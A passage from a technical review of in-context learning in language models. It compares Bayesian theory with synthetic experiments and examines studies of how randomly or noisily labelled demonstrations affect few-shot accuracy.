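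Xie and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Both became more accurate with more or longer examples, as the theorem predicts. The table gives accuracy with 64 examples of ten tokens each. It also gives validation loss, the average prediction error on new text like the training text, for the 50-token vocabulary.

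| Model | Parameters | Validation loss | Accuracy, 50-token vocabulary | Accuracy, 150-token vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% | 99.2% |

A larger vocabulary makes the task easier because fewer of the 100 hidden states share a token. Xie and colleagues emphasise that the 16-layer transformer beat the 12-layer one at the same loss, but the difference is within the margin of error. The LSTM is better evidence that loss does not determine in-context accuracy. With the smaller vocabulary, it was 11 points more accurate than the best transformer despite a slightly higher loss. Average loss on training-like text is therefore a poor measure of how close a model is to the ideal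 predictor on few-shot prompts, a gap that the pretraining term in Jiao and colleagues' theorem leaves open.

Accuracy also depended on the order of the examples. For ten sets of four examples, Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders with the smallest transformer, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40 points within a set. An exact predictor would ignore the order if the examples were independent given the concept. In GINC they are not quite independent, so an exact predictor's accuracy might also vary with the order. Xie and colleagues scored the models against the correct answers, so their results do not show how much of the variation an exact predictor would share.

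GPT-3, a real language model, also scored slightly higher with longer examples. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 69.8% with five short examples and 70.7% with five longer ones. Repeating the five short examples gave 69.6%, while ten different short examples gave 71.4%. These differences are small, but they fit the view that extra text helps when it adds evidence.

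When the prompts followed five new concepts, adding examples did not help the transformer. An ideal predictor would fail too, since its prior gives the new concepts zero probability. Tong and colleagues found the same limit in arithmetic modulo 17, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 16. They trained five transformers on three operations, $x+1$, $2x$ and $x-3$, then gave them demonstrations of $2x-1$, which applies all three in turn. The error rate stayed at about 0.96 even with 64 demonstrations, no better than guessing.

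When the demonstrations and the model's answer spelled out the three intermediate steps, the error fell from 0.46 with one demonstration to 0.008 with 64. With three steps that included unfamiliar operations, the error was between 0.87 and 0.90, so spelling out steps was not enough by itself.

In a version of GINC with 12 concepts and much more predictable transitions between properties, accuracy with a few examples was lower than with none, but it recovered as Xie and colleagues added more. They suspect that the prompt format caused the drop, because the jump from the end of one example to the start of the next is especially improbable in such predictable text. Testing whether the demonstrations themselves can mislead a predictor requires a different design, because all the examples in a GINC prompt come from one concept and their outputs are never deliberately wrong.

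### Regression tasks in groups

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, created a setting in which correct demonstrations can favour the wrong task and the exact posterior has a simple formula. Each task has a vector $w$, which gives the output $y = w^\top x$ plus noise, and a vector $\mu$, which is the average input. The tasks form $M$ groups:

$$P(\mu, w) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_m\, \mathcal{N}(\mu \mid \mu_m, \sigma_\mu^2 I)\; \mathcal{N}(w \mid w_m, \sigma_w^2 I).$$

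Here $\pi_m$ is the prior probability of group $m$, and $\mathcal{N}(\cdot \mid a, s^2 I)$ is the normal distribution with mean $a$ and variance $s^2$ in every direction. Every pretraining sequence consists of input-output pairs from a single task, so the shared-task clause always holds in training.

Demonstrations change this mixture in two ways. They reweight the groups, through the usual likelihood ratios, and they shift the centre of every group toward the function they follow. In one dimension, if the demonstrations follow $y = w^* x$ exactly, the new centre $\tilde w_m$ satisfies

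$$\tilde w_m - w^* = \frac{w_m - w^*}{1 + \delta_w \sum_i x_i^2}, \qquad \delta_w = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_y^2},$$

where $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of the label noise in pretraining. The ideal prediction multiplies the query input by the average of the shifted centres, weighted by the new group probabilities.

If the tasks in a group are very similar, $\delta_w$ is small and the centres move slowly, while the group probabilities can change exponentially fast. A few demonstrations then mostly select a group, which Lin and Lee call task retrieval. Many demonstrations move every centre to the demonstrated function, which they call task learning. Both effects follow from applying Bayes' rule once to the same prior, because shifting a centre means selecting among the tasks inside a group.

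### Correct demonstrations that raise the error

One of Lin and Lee's settings has two equally likely groups. In the first, inputs average +1 and the rule is $y = -x$; in the second, inputs average −1 and the rule is $y = x$. The demonstrations and the query have inputs that average +1 but follow $y = x$, so their inputs resemble the first group while their labels fit the second.

With Lin and Lee's noise levels, an average demonstration's input adds about 2 to the log odds of the first group, and its label subtracts only about 1. The average demonstration therefore favours the wrong rule by a factor of about 2.7, although its label is correct.

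The mean squared error starts at about 7.2, because the query's input already makes the first group more probable. It then rises toward 8, the error of always answering $-x$. After that it falls slowly, because $\delta_w$ is only 0.000625. It takes about 800 demonstrations to move the first group's centre halfway from −1 to +1, at which point the error is about 2. On average the first group stays more probable than the second throughout, so the fall in error comes from the movement of the first group's centre.

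Lin and Lee call this rise "early ascent" and prove a general version. Some number of demonstrations is worse than none if the tasks within each group are similar enough and relying entirely on the group that best fits the demonstrations would give a larger error than using no demonstrations. Fit depends on both inputs and labels, as in the log-odds rule.

In the two-group example, the shared-task clause holds and every label is correct. If we treat each group as a task, even the dominance clause holds for a typical prompt, because the query and the demonstrations all favour the first group. The dominant task is not the intended one, which was also the problem with the prompt that led to "Canberra" instead of "Sydney".

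Lin and Lee propose that early ascent explains some results with language models. GPT-3's accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 76.2% with no examples to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with several. They also gave GPT-3.5 the English question "What is the color of apple?" followed by its Korean translation, and then asked about a banana. Instead of translating the question, GPT-3.5 replied in Korean that bananas are yellow, apparently treating the task as answering questions.

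Their simulation shows that early ascent can occur without an awkward format, since their training sequences have the same format as the prompts. It does not show which explanation is right for GPT-3, whose drop on LAMBADA could have been caused by the prompt's format, the choice of a wrong task, or both.

### Biased labels and the rule a + b + 1

The same formulas predict the opposite pattern, an error that first falls and then rises. This happens when the demonstrations follow a function $w^*$ that is close to a familiar function $w_\alpha$, and the experimenter scores the answers against $w_\alpha$. At first the demonstrations identify the familiar group, which reduces the error. Later they shift the group's centre to $w^*$, which moves the answers away from $w_\alpha$, so the error rises.

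For a range of $k$, the number of demonstrations, Lin and Lee bound the error by

$$B \min\big\{1,\; \big[2k\delta_w(1+\tau_x^2)\big]^2\big\} \;+\; \text{terms that shrink as } k \text{ grows}.$$

Here $\tau_x^2$ is the variance of the demonstration inputs in each dimension, and $B$ is the squared distance between $w_\alpha$ and $w^*$ times the average squared length of an input. The shrinking terms measure uncertainty about the group. The first term grows with $k^2$ up to a ceiling, which corresponds to fully adopting the biased function. Lin and Lee call the pattern "bounded efficacy" because biased labels help only up to a point.

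One computed example had four groups of tasks whose centres formed a tetrahedron, and the demonstrated function lay between two of the centres. When the tasks within each group were similar, the nearest group's weight rose first, and then all four centres moved to the demonstrated function.

Lin and Lee then looked for the pattern in GPT-4. Each demonstration had two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 10 and 99, separated by the sign "(?)", and an output equal to $a + b + 1$. The table shows their error rates converted into shares of answers.

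| Demonstrations | Answered $a+b$ | Answered $a+b+1$ | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% | 29.8% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% | 3.7% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% | 1.9% |

With no demonstrations, GPT-4 often replied that it could not tell what the sign meant. In three of the four sample replies Lin and Lee print, it asked for more information, and in the fourth it gave the ordinary sum. With two demonstrations, 73(?)80=154 and 59(?)22=82, it answered 151 for 54(?)97, which is the ordinary sum, although both demonstrations give one more than the sum. With eight demonstrations, three of the four sample answers were one more than the sum.

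A Bayesian predictor can behave this way only if its addition task allows for wrong answers, because otherwise the first demonstration would rule that task out.

The later rows do not fit a simple choice between two tasks. The odds of answering $a+b+1$ instead of $a+b$ rose by a factor of about 13 between two and four demonstrations, 4.7 between four and eight, and 1.5 between eight and sixteen. If every demonstration carried the same independent evidence, these factors would increase, because each step adds more demonstrations than the last. The comparison is rough because the odds come from shares of answers to many prompts, not from posterior probabilities. But the odds would level off in a similar way for a predictor that allows some chance that the query follows ordinary addition, whatever task the demonstrations follow.

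In a poster for the same paper, Lin and Lee give the probabilities for a single prompt to GPT-3.5. After three demonstrations of the biased rule with the sign "@", the model assigned a probability of 93% to the ordinary answer to "5 @ 8" and 0.6% to the biased answer. After 30 more demonstrations, the probabilities were 12% and 66%.

Lin and Lee interpret the change as a switch from retrieving addition to learning a new rule. But a predictor that already had both rules in its prior, with addition far more probable, would also answer with the sum first and the biased rule later, just as the film-review predictor switched from "normal" to "flipped". One can distinguish a change of group from a change within a group in the regression setting, where the exact posterior is available, but not from GPT-4's answers.

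Lin and Lee also trained ten-layer transformers on the regression tasks and compared them with the exact predictor. The transformers came close to it, but matched it less well with more groups (up to 20) or more input dimensions (up to 32). The two-group curve described above comes from the exact formulas, so this comparison supports it only indirectly. Lin and Lee note that their demonstrations have no label noise and that real language tasks are not linear.

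### Ambiguous demonstrations in modular arithmetic

Tong and colleagues varied the amount of evidence directly. Their three tasks, addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 17, are equally likely, and addition is the true one. A label is right with probability 0.95 and otherwise takes one of the 16 wrong values at random. The input (0, 0) is completely ambiguous because all three tasks give 0. The tasks give three different answers for 242 of the 289 possible inputs, so these inputs identify the task.

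If a fraction $\lambda$ of the demonstrations use identifying inputs and the rest use (0, 0), the average evidence for addition over either rival is

$$0.946875 \times \log 304 \times \lambda \approx 5.41\,\lambda$$

per demonstration. A correctly labelled identifying demonstration favours addition by 304 to 1, because 0.95 is 304 times the probability of any particular wrong label.

The table compares the exact posterior probability of the two wrong tasks with the task error of five small transformers that Tong and colleagues trained to infer the task.

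| Demonstrations | Exact, 25% identifying | Transformers, 25% identifying | Exact, all identifying | Transformers, all identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.660 | 0.041 | 0.499 |
| 4 | 0.221 | 0.558 | 0.0003 | 0.183 |
| 16 | 0.012 | 0.287 | below $10^{-16}$ | 0.014 |
| 64 | 0.00000001 | 0.048 | below $10^{-16}$ | 0.003 |

In the exact column for 25%, the posterior concentrates on addition even though about three quarters of the demonstrations carry no information, so demonstrations don't each have to favour the right task. The compact bound of Jiao and colleagues gives no guarantee for any prompt that contains even one (0, 0) demonstration. That demonstration has an ambiguity of 2/3, and so does the query alone, which makes $\varepsilon$ equal to 6.

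Tong and colleagues conclude that the transformers reproduce the predicted dependence on evidence. The direction does match the prediction, since the error falls with more demonstrations and, almost always, with a larger share of demonstrations that identify the task. But the transformers use the evidence very inefficiently. When all the inputs identify the task, an exact predictor reaches an error of 0.04 after one demonstration, while the transformers still have an error of 0.06 after eight.

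Part of the difference in the 25% condition may come from unusual prompts. The transformers were trained on uniformly chosen inputs, so they would almost never have seen a prompt that repeats (0, 0) dozens of times. Unusual prompts cannot explain much of the gap when all the inputs identify the task, because most of the training inputs did too.

A related experiment by Tong and colleagues tested repeated instructions, whose effect depends on whether the predictor counts each copy as new evidence. They trained some transformers on prompts that repeated one instruction throughout and others on prompts with a freshly drawn instruction each time. Every demonstration was (0, 0), so only the instructions could indicate the task. The transformers trained on freshly drawn instructions responded to the number of distinct instructions, while those trained on a repeated instruction did not measurably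 do so.

The same architecture can therefore learn either way of counting from its training data. However, the fitted increase in log odds was only about 0.001 per distinct instruction, whereas replacing an instruction for addition with one for subtraction should change the log odds by about 2.6 for each independent instruction.

### Task families and noisy labels

Wakayama and Suzuki obtained a much closer match to the exact predictor in the experiment that accompanies their theorem. Their tasks have five inputs and belong to one of two equally likely families, $y = w^\top x$ and $y = w^\top \tanh(x)$, with a little noise. They computed two predictors, one that is given the family in advance and one that must infer it from the examples. The error of their 12-layer transformer closely followed that of the second predictor, and the distance between the transformer and this predictor generally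 shrank with more or longer training prompts.

The two families are unusually easy to tell apart. The coefficients in $w$ average +3 in the linear family and −3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. One or two examples usually show whether outputs rise or fall with the inputs, so the predictor can identify the family without distinguishing a straight line from a curve. In a harder experiment with three families, more noise slowed identification, but the transformer's predictions still stayed close to those of the exact predictor.

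Noise of this kind weakens the evidence without favouring a rival rule. *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) treats noise in training and noise in the prompt as separate quantities. It trains transformers on linear regression with normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma_{\text{train}}^2$ in the demonstration labels and tests them with noise of variance $\sigma_{\text{test}}^2$.

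A simple case shows why noise in the training labels should be separated from noise in the prompt labels. Suppose a linear function has one coefficient with a standard normal prior, and the prompt has four demonstrations with inputs of +1 or −1. An ideal predictor for noise-free training data fits the demonstrations exactly. If the prompt labels have noise of variance 1, the mean squared error of its coefficient is 0.25. A predictor whose training data had the same noise gives the labels less weight and has an error of 0.20. If the prompt labels are clean, the first predictor does better, with an error of 0 against 0.04. How well a model handles wrong labels therefore depends partly on how often its training data contained them.

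The noise-tolerant transformers in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* were trained with label noise, so a network trained only on correct labels might do worse.

### Differences from web text

In all four of the main settings (GINC, Lin and Lee's regression, the modular arithmetic, and Wakayama and Suzuki's families), each training sequence comes from a single task, so the networks have learned to predict sequences in which the shared-task clause always holds. With small models, a researcher could train a second network on sequences that sometimes switch tasks, then give both networks the same mixed prompts. If the training were otherwise identical, any consistent difference between the networks would come from the switching. Tong and colleagues' comparison of copied and independent instructions has this design, but it tests instructions rather than demonstrations.

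Web text surely contains documents that change subject, quizzes with wrong answers and people who correct each other, in unknown proportions. The effect of random labels on an ideal predictor depends on whether its set of tasks includes one with arbitrary labels. Researchers can choose whether to include that task in a synthetic experiment, but the results cannot show whether a model trained on web text has learned it, or what prior probability the model assigns to it.

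The training format also makes the synthetic results look better than one should expect from language models. Except for those trained on GINC, the networks were trained directly for in-context learning, on lists of input-output pairs like those in the test prompts. Such lists appear only occasionally in the web text used to train language models. Close agreement with Bayes' rule after direct training shows that a transformer can learn the calculation, but it doesn't provide an estimate of a language model's error on a few-shot prompt.

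Failures in small models may not carry over to large language models either. A network trained on five concepts or three operations can do well by memorising them, without learning a method that works for new tasks. Gibson and colleagues found that their transformers did learn such a method when trained on many tasks. Pan and colleagues' largest language models could match classes to arbitrary symbols, which one would not expect from the GINC result on unseen concepts.

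## Language models given randomly labelled demonstrations

Nobody can compute the exact Bayesian answer for a model trained on web text, so researchers change the prompt and see how the model's answers change. The simplest change is to replace every demonstration's label with one drawn at random from the label set, while still scoring the model's answers against the true labels. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that this barely hurt performance, and much of the later work on the question responds to their paper.

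### The 2022 experiment

Min and colleagues tested six language models with two methods of choosing a label, which makes twelve set-ups. The models range from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. One, MetaICL, is a GPT-2 Large with extra training on prompts made of demonstrations. The direct method picks the label that is most probable after the input. The channel method puts the label before the input and picks the label that makes the input most probable.

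The questions came from 16 classification datasets and 10 multiple-choice datasets, on subjects such as sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase and school science. Prompts normally had 16 demonstrations, and each result is an average over five random selections of demonstrations. GPT-3 and the largest of the other models ran on only six datasets, with three selections. The score was accuracy for multiple choice and, for classification, macro-F1, which weights rare and common classes equally.

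Models generally scored much higher with correctly labelled demonstrations than with no demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered the score by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all set-ups, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. For MetaICL, the drop was 0.1 to 0.9 points.

Min and colleagues varied the share of correct labels from 0% to 100% on nine of the datasets. With every label wrong, MetaICL kept 92% of the gain from demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, kept 97% of the gain in multiple choice. In classification it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no demonstrations.

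Multiple choice may be less sensitive to wrong labels because its wrong answers follow no rule. The options for "What creates a valley?" are feet, rock, water and sand, and the next question has different options. Consistently choosing wrong answers therefore doesn't define another task that a model could apply to the query. In a two-label task, however, making every label wrong swaps the two labels, which is a rule the model could apply.

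Random labels lowered scores by 0.8 to 1.6 points for almost every number of demonstrations tested. Beyond eight demonstrations, scores hardly rose, even with correct labels. Prompt templates written by hand for each dataset gave the same pattern.

If the pairing of inputs with labels contributes so little, something else in the demonstrations must produce the gain. Min and colleagues altered the randomly labelled prompts further to find it.

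| Change to the demonstrations | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences replace the inputs | 3 to 16 points lower, except for MetaICL with the direct method |
| Random English words replace the label set | 5 to 16 points lower with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
| Only the inputs remain, or only the labels | Close to the score without demonstrations, or worse |

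They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which labels are available and how the text is formatted. The model then relies on a connection between inputs and labels that it learned in pretraining. This is close to pure task recognition as Pan and colleagues later defined it. It also fits the Bayesian accounts in which the inputs provide much of the evidence about the task.

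Min and colleagues reported several exceptions. On a dataset of financial news, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points with random labels. More importantly, three of the models did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets with the direct method, even when the labels were correct, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much there.

### Two measures of the effect of labels

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, repeated the test on 17 classification datasets with GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. They used accuracy instead of macro-F1 and looked at each dataset separately. They also proposed two measures of the effect's size.

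Label-correctness sensitivity is the slope $\beta_1$ of a straight line fitted to the score $y$ at different percentages $s$ of correct labels:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s.$$

The ground-truth label effect ratio, or GLER, compares the loss from random labels with the whole gain from correctly labelled demonstrations:

$$\mathrm{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{none}}}.$$

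Yoo and colleagues limit the ratio to values between 0, where random labels work as well as correct ones, and 1, where random labels remove the entire gain.

TREC, a dataset of questions classified by the type of answer they require, illustrates the measures. GPT-J's accuracy on TREC was 49.24% with correct labels, 28.08% with random labels and 21.60% without demonstrations. The ratio is therefore (49.24 − 28.08)/(49.24 − 21.60) = 21.16/27.64, or about 0.77. With 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% correct labels, accuracy was 17.92%, 30.20%, 39.00%, 46.88% and 49.24%. The fitted slope is 0.317, so accuracy falls by about a third of a percentage point for each additional percentage point of wrong labels.

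That is typical of the direct method, for which Yoo and colleagues give an average sensitivity of 0.309 across the 17 datasets. But individual results vary widely. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, random labels lowered accuracy by about 3 points for GPT-NeoX and about 37 for GPT-J, which left GPT-J far below its accuracy without demonstrations. The raw ratio for GPT-J is 2.5, which the limit reduces to 1, so GLER gives the same value to labels that only remove the gain from demonstrations and labels that lower accuracy further.

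Assigning labels at random changes their proportions as well as their pairing with inputs, so some of the measured effect has nothing to do with whether a label matches its input. In a dataset on racial hate speech, GPT-J scored 78.16% with correct labels and 55.17% with random ones, a GLER of 0.50. But its score with correct labels was the same in all five runs, and its macro-F1 of 43.87 is exactly what it would get by always giving the more common label. When Yoo and colleagues shuffled the correct labels among the inputs, which keeps the proportions, accuracy was again 78.16%, so the model was copying the majority label in both cases.

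Yoo and colleagues suspected this problem and repeated the test on the unbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label in the demonstrations. Average sensitivity was then 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J, so label proportions explain only part of the effect. Min and colleagues had seen a milder form of the problem. When they drew random labels in their true proportions, GPT-J's performance loss with the channel method fell from 5.0 to 3.5 points.

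### Losing confidence before losing accuracy

The probability a model assigns to its answer can fall a lot without the answer changing. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) therefore measured the probability of the correct label as well as accuracy in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They tested LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that fit in the context, and averaged the results over 500 random sets of demonstrations.

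In almost every case where the model did better than guessing when given correctly labelled demonstrations, random labels reduced the average log probability of the correct answer. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the reduction was 0.51 on SST-2 and 0.80 on a news-topic task. The typical probability of the correct answer therefore fell to about 60% ($e^{-0.51}$) and 45% ($e^{-0.80}$), respectively, of its value with correctly labelled demonstrations.

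Random labels affected accuracy less than they affected the predicted probabilities. On SST-2, the probabilities got worse for all the Falcon models, but only the 40-billion-parameter version lost much accuracy. The LLaMA models lost accuracy more often, sometimes falling to chance level.

Randomly labelled demonstrations improved some small models' predictions compared with no demonstrations. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to task recognition, as Min and colleagues would. But correct labels improved the predictions more, so task recognition did not account for the whole benefit of the demonstrations.

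The effect of random labels also depends on how the demonstrations are chosen. The experiments above drew them at random, but people who build prompts often look for examples that resemble the query. Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, compared several ways of choosing 16 demonstrations, using 15 GPT and OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters. Choosing the examples closest in meaning to the query worked best overall. When they randomised the labels of these examples, performance dropped sharply on almost every dataset they checked. One exception was RTE, a textual-entailment dataset.

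A likely reason is that the label of a very similar example is a good guess at the query's label, so a model that copies from the nearest example is more accurate when the labels are correct and less accurate when they are wrong. In the simplest Bayesian theories, a label affects the answer only through the posterior over tasks, so an example's similarity to the query has no separate effect. The experiment does not test whether copying is the cause.

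### Why the early results disagree

In a task with two labels, half of all random labels are correct on average, so for such tasks Min and colleagues' main comparison was between 100% and about 50% correct labels. If the score falls linearly with the share of wrong labels, this comparison measures only half the effect of making every label wrong. With TREC's six labels, only a sixth of random labels are correct on average, and random labels lower the score more.

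Averaging over many datasets hides much of the remaining effect of the labels, because the mean includes tasks that the model cannot do, where the labels make no difference. Yoo and colleagues found that the datasets with a sensitivity below 0.1 were mostly ones on which the models hardly beat guessing. For their other experiments, they kept only eight datasets on which the models did well.

Sensitivity to the labels also depends on the prompt and the scoring method. Longer templates with a fuller description of the task reduced it, as one would expect if the description identifies the task before the model reaches the labels. The channel method, which Min and colleagues used for several of their main results, also reduced it. More demonstrations increased it, at least between 1 and 16. Kossen and colleagues likewise found that the damage from random labels grew with the number of demonstrations,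 well beyond the 16 in the original experiment.

Randomly labelled demonstrations generally reduce performance more in larger models. In *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave three models 16 demonstrations from each of six classification datasets and changed a set share of the labels to other classes. They also fine-tuned the models on the same examples, adjusting the weights by ordinary training. The table gives average macro-F1.

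| Wrong labels | GPT-2 Large (0.8 billion) | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | GPT-J (6 billion) | GPT-J, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.9 | 40.0 | 47.3 | 44.8 |
| 25% | 36.4 | 40.6 | 42.0 | 41.2 |
| 50% | 32.0 | 36.2 | 36.3 | 36.8 |
| 75% | 29.8 | 33.5 | 30.9 | 30.5 |
| 100% | 29.4 | 33.5 | 29.4 | 25.4 |

GPT-J was the best of the three with correct labels but had no advantage once most labels were wrong. With up to 75% of the labels wrong, its performance also fell slightly more than the fine-tuned version's. If the demonstrations only served to identify a familiar task, we would expect performance to fall much less as more labels were wrong.

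In tests by Yoo and colleagues, sensitivity to the labels rose with model size up to about 6 billion parameters and then levelled off, with GPT-3 no more sensitive than GPT-J. They had expected larger models to be less sensitive, because those models have more prior knowledge to fall back on. Kossen and colleagues found the most consistent losses from random labels in their largest model. The models in these studies differ in training data as well as size, so the comparison does not show that size is the cause.

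### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The language models discussed above are all transformers, which can look back at every earlier token. A state-space model compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory that it updates as it reads. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) compared three transformers, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba2) and two hybrids of the two (Hymba and Zamba2), all with roughly one billion parameters. It tested them on 16 classification and multiple-choice datasets with 4 to 32 demonstrations, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% had correct labels.

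Every model's score depended on the share of correct labels, which Wang, Tse and Zhu say contradicts Min and colleagues. Adding demonstrations lowered the scores when at most 25% of the labels were correct. At 75%, it raised them for every model except Mamba2 and Zamba2, which gained little even when all the labels were correct.

The log-odds rule predicts this if the only alternative to the true task is its reversal, since a longer prompt then adds evidence for whichever task most of the labels support. The match is only qualitative, because scores stopped changing much after about eight demonstrations, whereas an ideal predictor would keep accumulating evidence. Results were similar across designs, which suggests that the effect does not depend on the transformer's ability to look back at each label.

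*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested newer transformers, including Qwen3-8B, and separated the effect of wrong labels from that of missing ones. In one task, the model had to name an animal (dog, cat, bird or fish) from a description, after eight demonstrations. Three models had accuracies of 78% to about 90% with a balanced set of correct labels, and 45% to 73% with random labels. When all eight demonstrations had the same label and the right answer was a different one, all three had an accuracy of 0%.

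Liu regards the random-label result as support for Min and colleagues, since the models still did far better than the 25% expected from guessing. Random labels had a larger effect on the probabilities. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 0.82 to 0.31 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.56 to 0.46 in the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

Liu explains both results by proposing that the model chooses among the labels in the demonstrations, which usually include the right one even when they are assigned at random. In a two-animal version of the task, Liu replaced the labels with a mixture of five meaningless words, such as "foo" and "vex". The models gave 42% to 67% of their probability to these words and less than 0.2% to "dog". This extends Min and colleagues' finding that random English words do more harm than random labels from the right set.

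Liu argues that the result contradicts the theory of Xie and colleagues, because meaningless labels match no known concept and so should not stop the model from giving the sensible answer. That conclusion depends on which tasks the predictor considers. An ordinary animal-naming task gives "foo" almost no probability, so eight such labels are overwhelming evidence against it. If the prior includes a task that assigns arbitrary words to inputs, that task will become far more probable than animal naming, and the ideal answer will be one of the words already used. The experiment counts against Bayesian accounts that omit such a task.

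Liu also found that, with seven misleading demonstrations and one correct one, accuracy was 100% if the correct one came last and 0% if it came first. This result is harder to reconcile with Bayesian prediction, in which the order of independent demonstrations does not matter.

Min and colleagues guessed that correct outputs might be unnecessary in open-ended tasks too, but left the question to others. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tests something close to this in two models that take audio input, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal, by pairing each clip with another clip's label. Transcription got worse. A transcript of a different recording shows the model little more than the format, whereas mismatched labels could still show it the possible answers when the task was to recognise a speaker's emotion (four options) or gender (two).

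A model without useful prior knowledge of a task can rely only on how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026), shuffling the labels reduced a small transformer's accuracy on an artificial two-class task from 78.3% to about chance (49.6%).

Neither Liu nor Wang, Tse and Zhu tested a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. Nguyen and colleagues tested current models with an unreliable description, but their prompt stated the probability that the description was wrong, whereas a prompt with mislabelled examples usually contains no such warning.

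### Partly wrong labels and how to repair them

Annotators of real datasets usually get some labels wrong rather than labelling everything at random, and their errors tend to fall on difficult cases. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows that the kind of error matters as well as the number. It compares two equally accurate sets of labels in long prompts to Llama base models. A language model generated one set, and the other was the correct set with random errors added. The generated labels always gave substantially better results.

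The paper suggests that the generated labels agree better with the model's own understanding of the task. In terms of likelihood ratios, an error the model could have made itself is fairly probable under the intended task, so it provides little evidence against that task. A random error on an easy case is much less probable and therefore more misleading. Tests with random errors may therefore overstate the damage from ordinary annotation mistakes.

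Kang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, propose correcting the labels before the main model receives them. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large to take ten demonstrations together and output a corrected list of labels. They trained it on the 10% of each dataset that they assumed to be clean, after adding artificial errors. The main model's weights stay the same.

They tested the method on paraphrase detection, five-level sentiment and hate speech, with up to half the labels wrong. The largest gains came at the highest noise levels. In paraphrase detection with the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, making half the labels wrong reduced accuracy from 78.4% to 51.5%, and the correction step brought it back to 76.2%. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the averages over all noise levels were:

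| Task | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection | 71.99% | 77.15% |
| Five-level sentiment | 47.21% | 49.49% |
| Hate speech | 63.71% | 70.21% |

Correcting ten labels together worked better than correcting them in groups of two or five, which suggests that the correcting model uses the other demonstrations to detect errors. The method needs a clean sample, about 370 examples in the paraphrase dataset. Someone with that many clean examples could use ten of them as the demonstrations, though there would be fewer to choose from when looking for examples similar to the query. Kang and colleagues compare their method with four other ways of handling noisy labels, but not with drawing demonstrations directly from the clean sample.

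*On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (2024) proposes comparing the probability a language model assigns to each candidate demonstration with the probabilities it assigns to others of similar meaning. If a candidate is unusually improbable for its group, its output is probably wrong, and the method replaces the candidate with a similar one. The method doesn't need a clean sample, but it does require most of the outputs in the pool to be correct. It could also discard correct examples of a task if the model assigns low probability to the outputs the task calls for.

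### Weak evidence or a strong prior

Min and colleagues' result has two natural Bayesian explanations. The first is that a wrong label is nearly as probable as a correct one under the intended task, so even a long list of wrong labels provides little evidence against that task. The second is that each label provides real evidence, but the prior and the evidence from the inputs favour the intended task so strongly that 16 labels seldom outweigh them. If the second explanation is right, performance should fall further as prompts get longer or the share of wrong labels grows.

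For models that can do the task, the later results favour the second explanation. The damage grows with the number of demonstrations and the share of wrong labels, and it shows in the probabilities even when the top answer stays the same. MetaICL is the clearest case for the first explanation, since its answers hardly depended on the labels. Min and colleagues suspect that its extra training taught it to use the simpler features of demonstrations and ignore the pairing of inputs with labels.

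A strong prior is not the whole explanation either, because random labels cancel only on average. In the film-review example with likelihood ratios of 19 to 1, about one in ten prompts with 16 random labels has so many more wrong labels than right ones that they overcome prior odds of a million to one. A predictor that considers only the normal task and its reversal would be confidently wrong on those prompts and confidently right on most others. Kossen and colleagues found instead that random labels made the Falcon models' predictions on SST-2 less certain, which is how a predictor that also allows for arbitrary labels would behave.

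Random labels are also an imperfect test of the task-consistency assumption. They violate the shared-task clause, because no task produced them, but they can satisfy the dominance clause, which concerns the posterior after a single demonstration and so depends on the prior. If the prior odds favour the normal task by a million to one, the posterior odds after a wrongly labelled review still favour it by more than 50,000 to one, so every demonstration satisfies the clause. Jiao and colleagues' theorem nevertheless gives no guarantee for a prompt with even one such review, because the same strong prior makes their constant $c$ a million.

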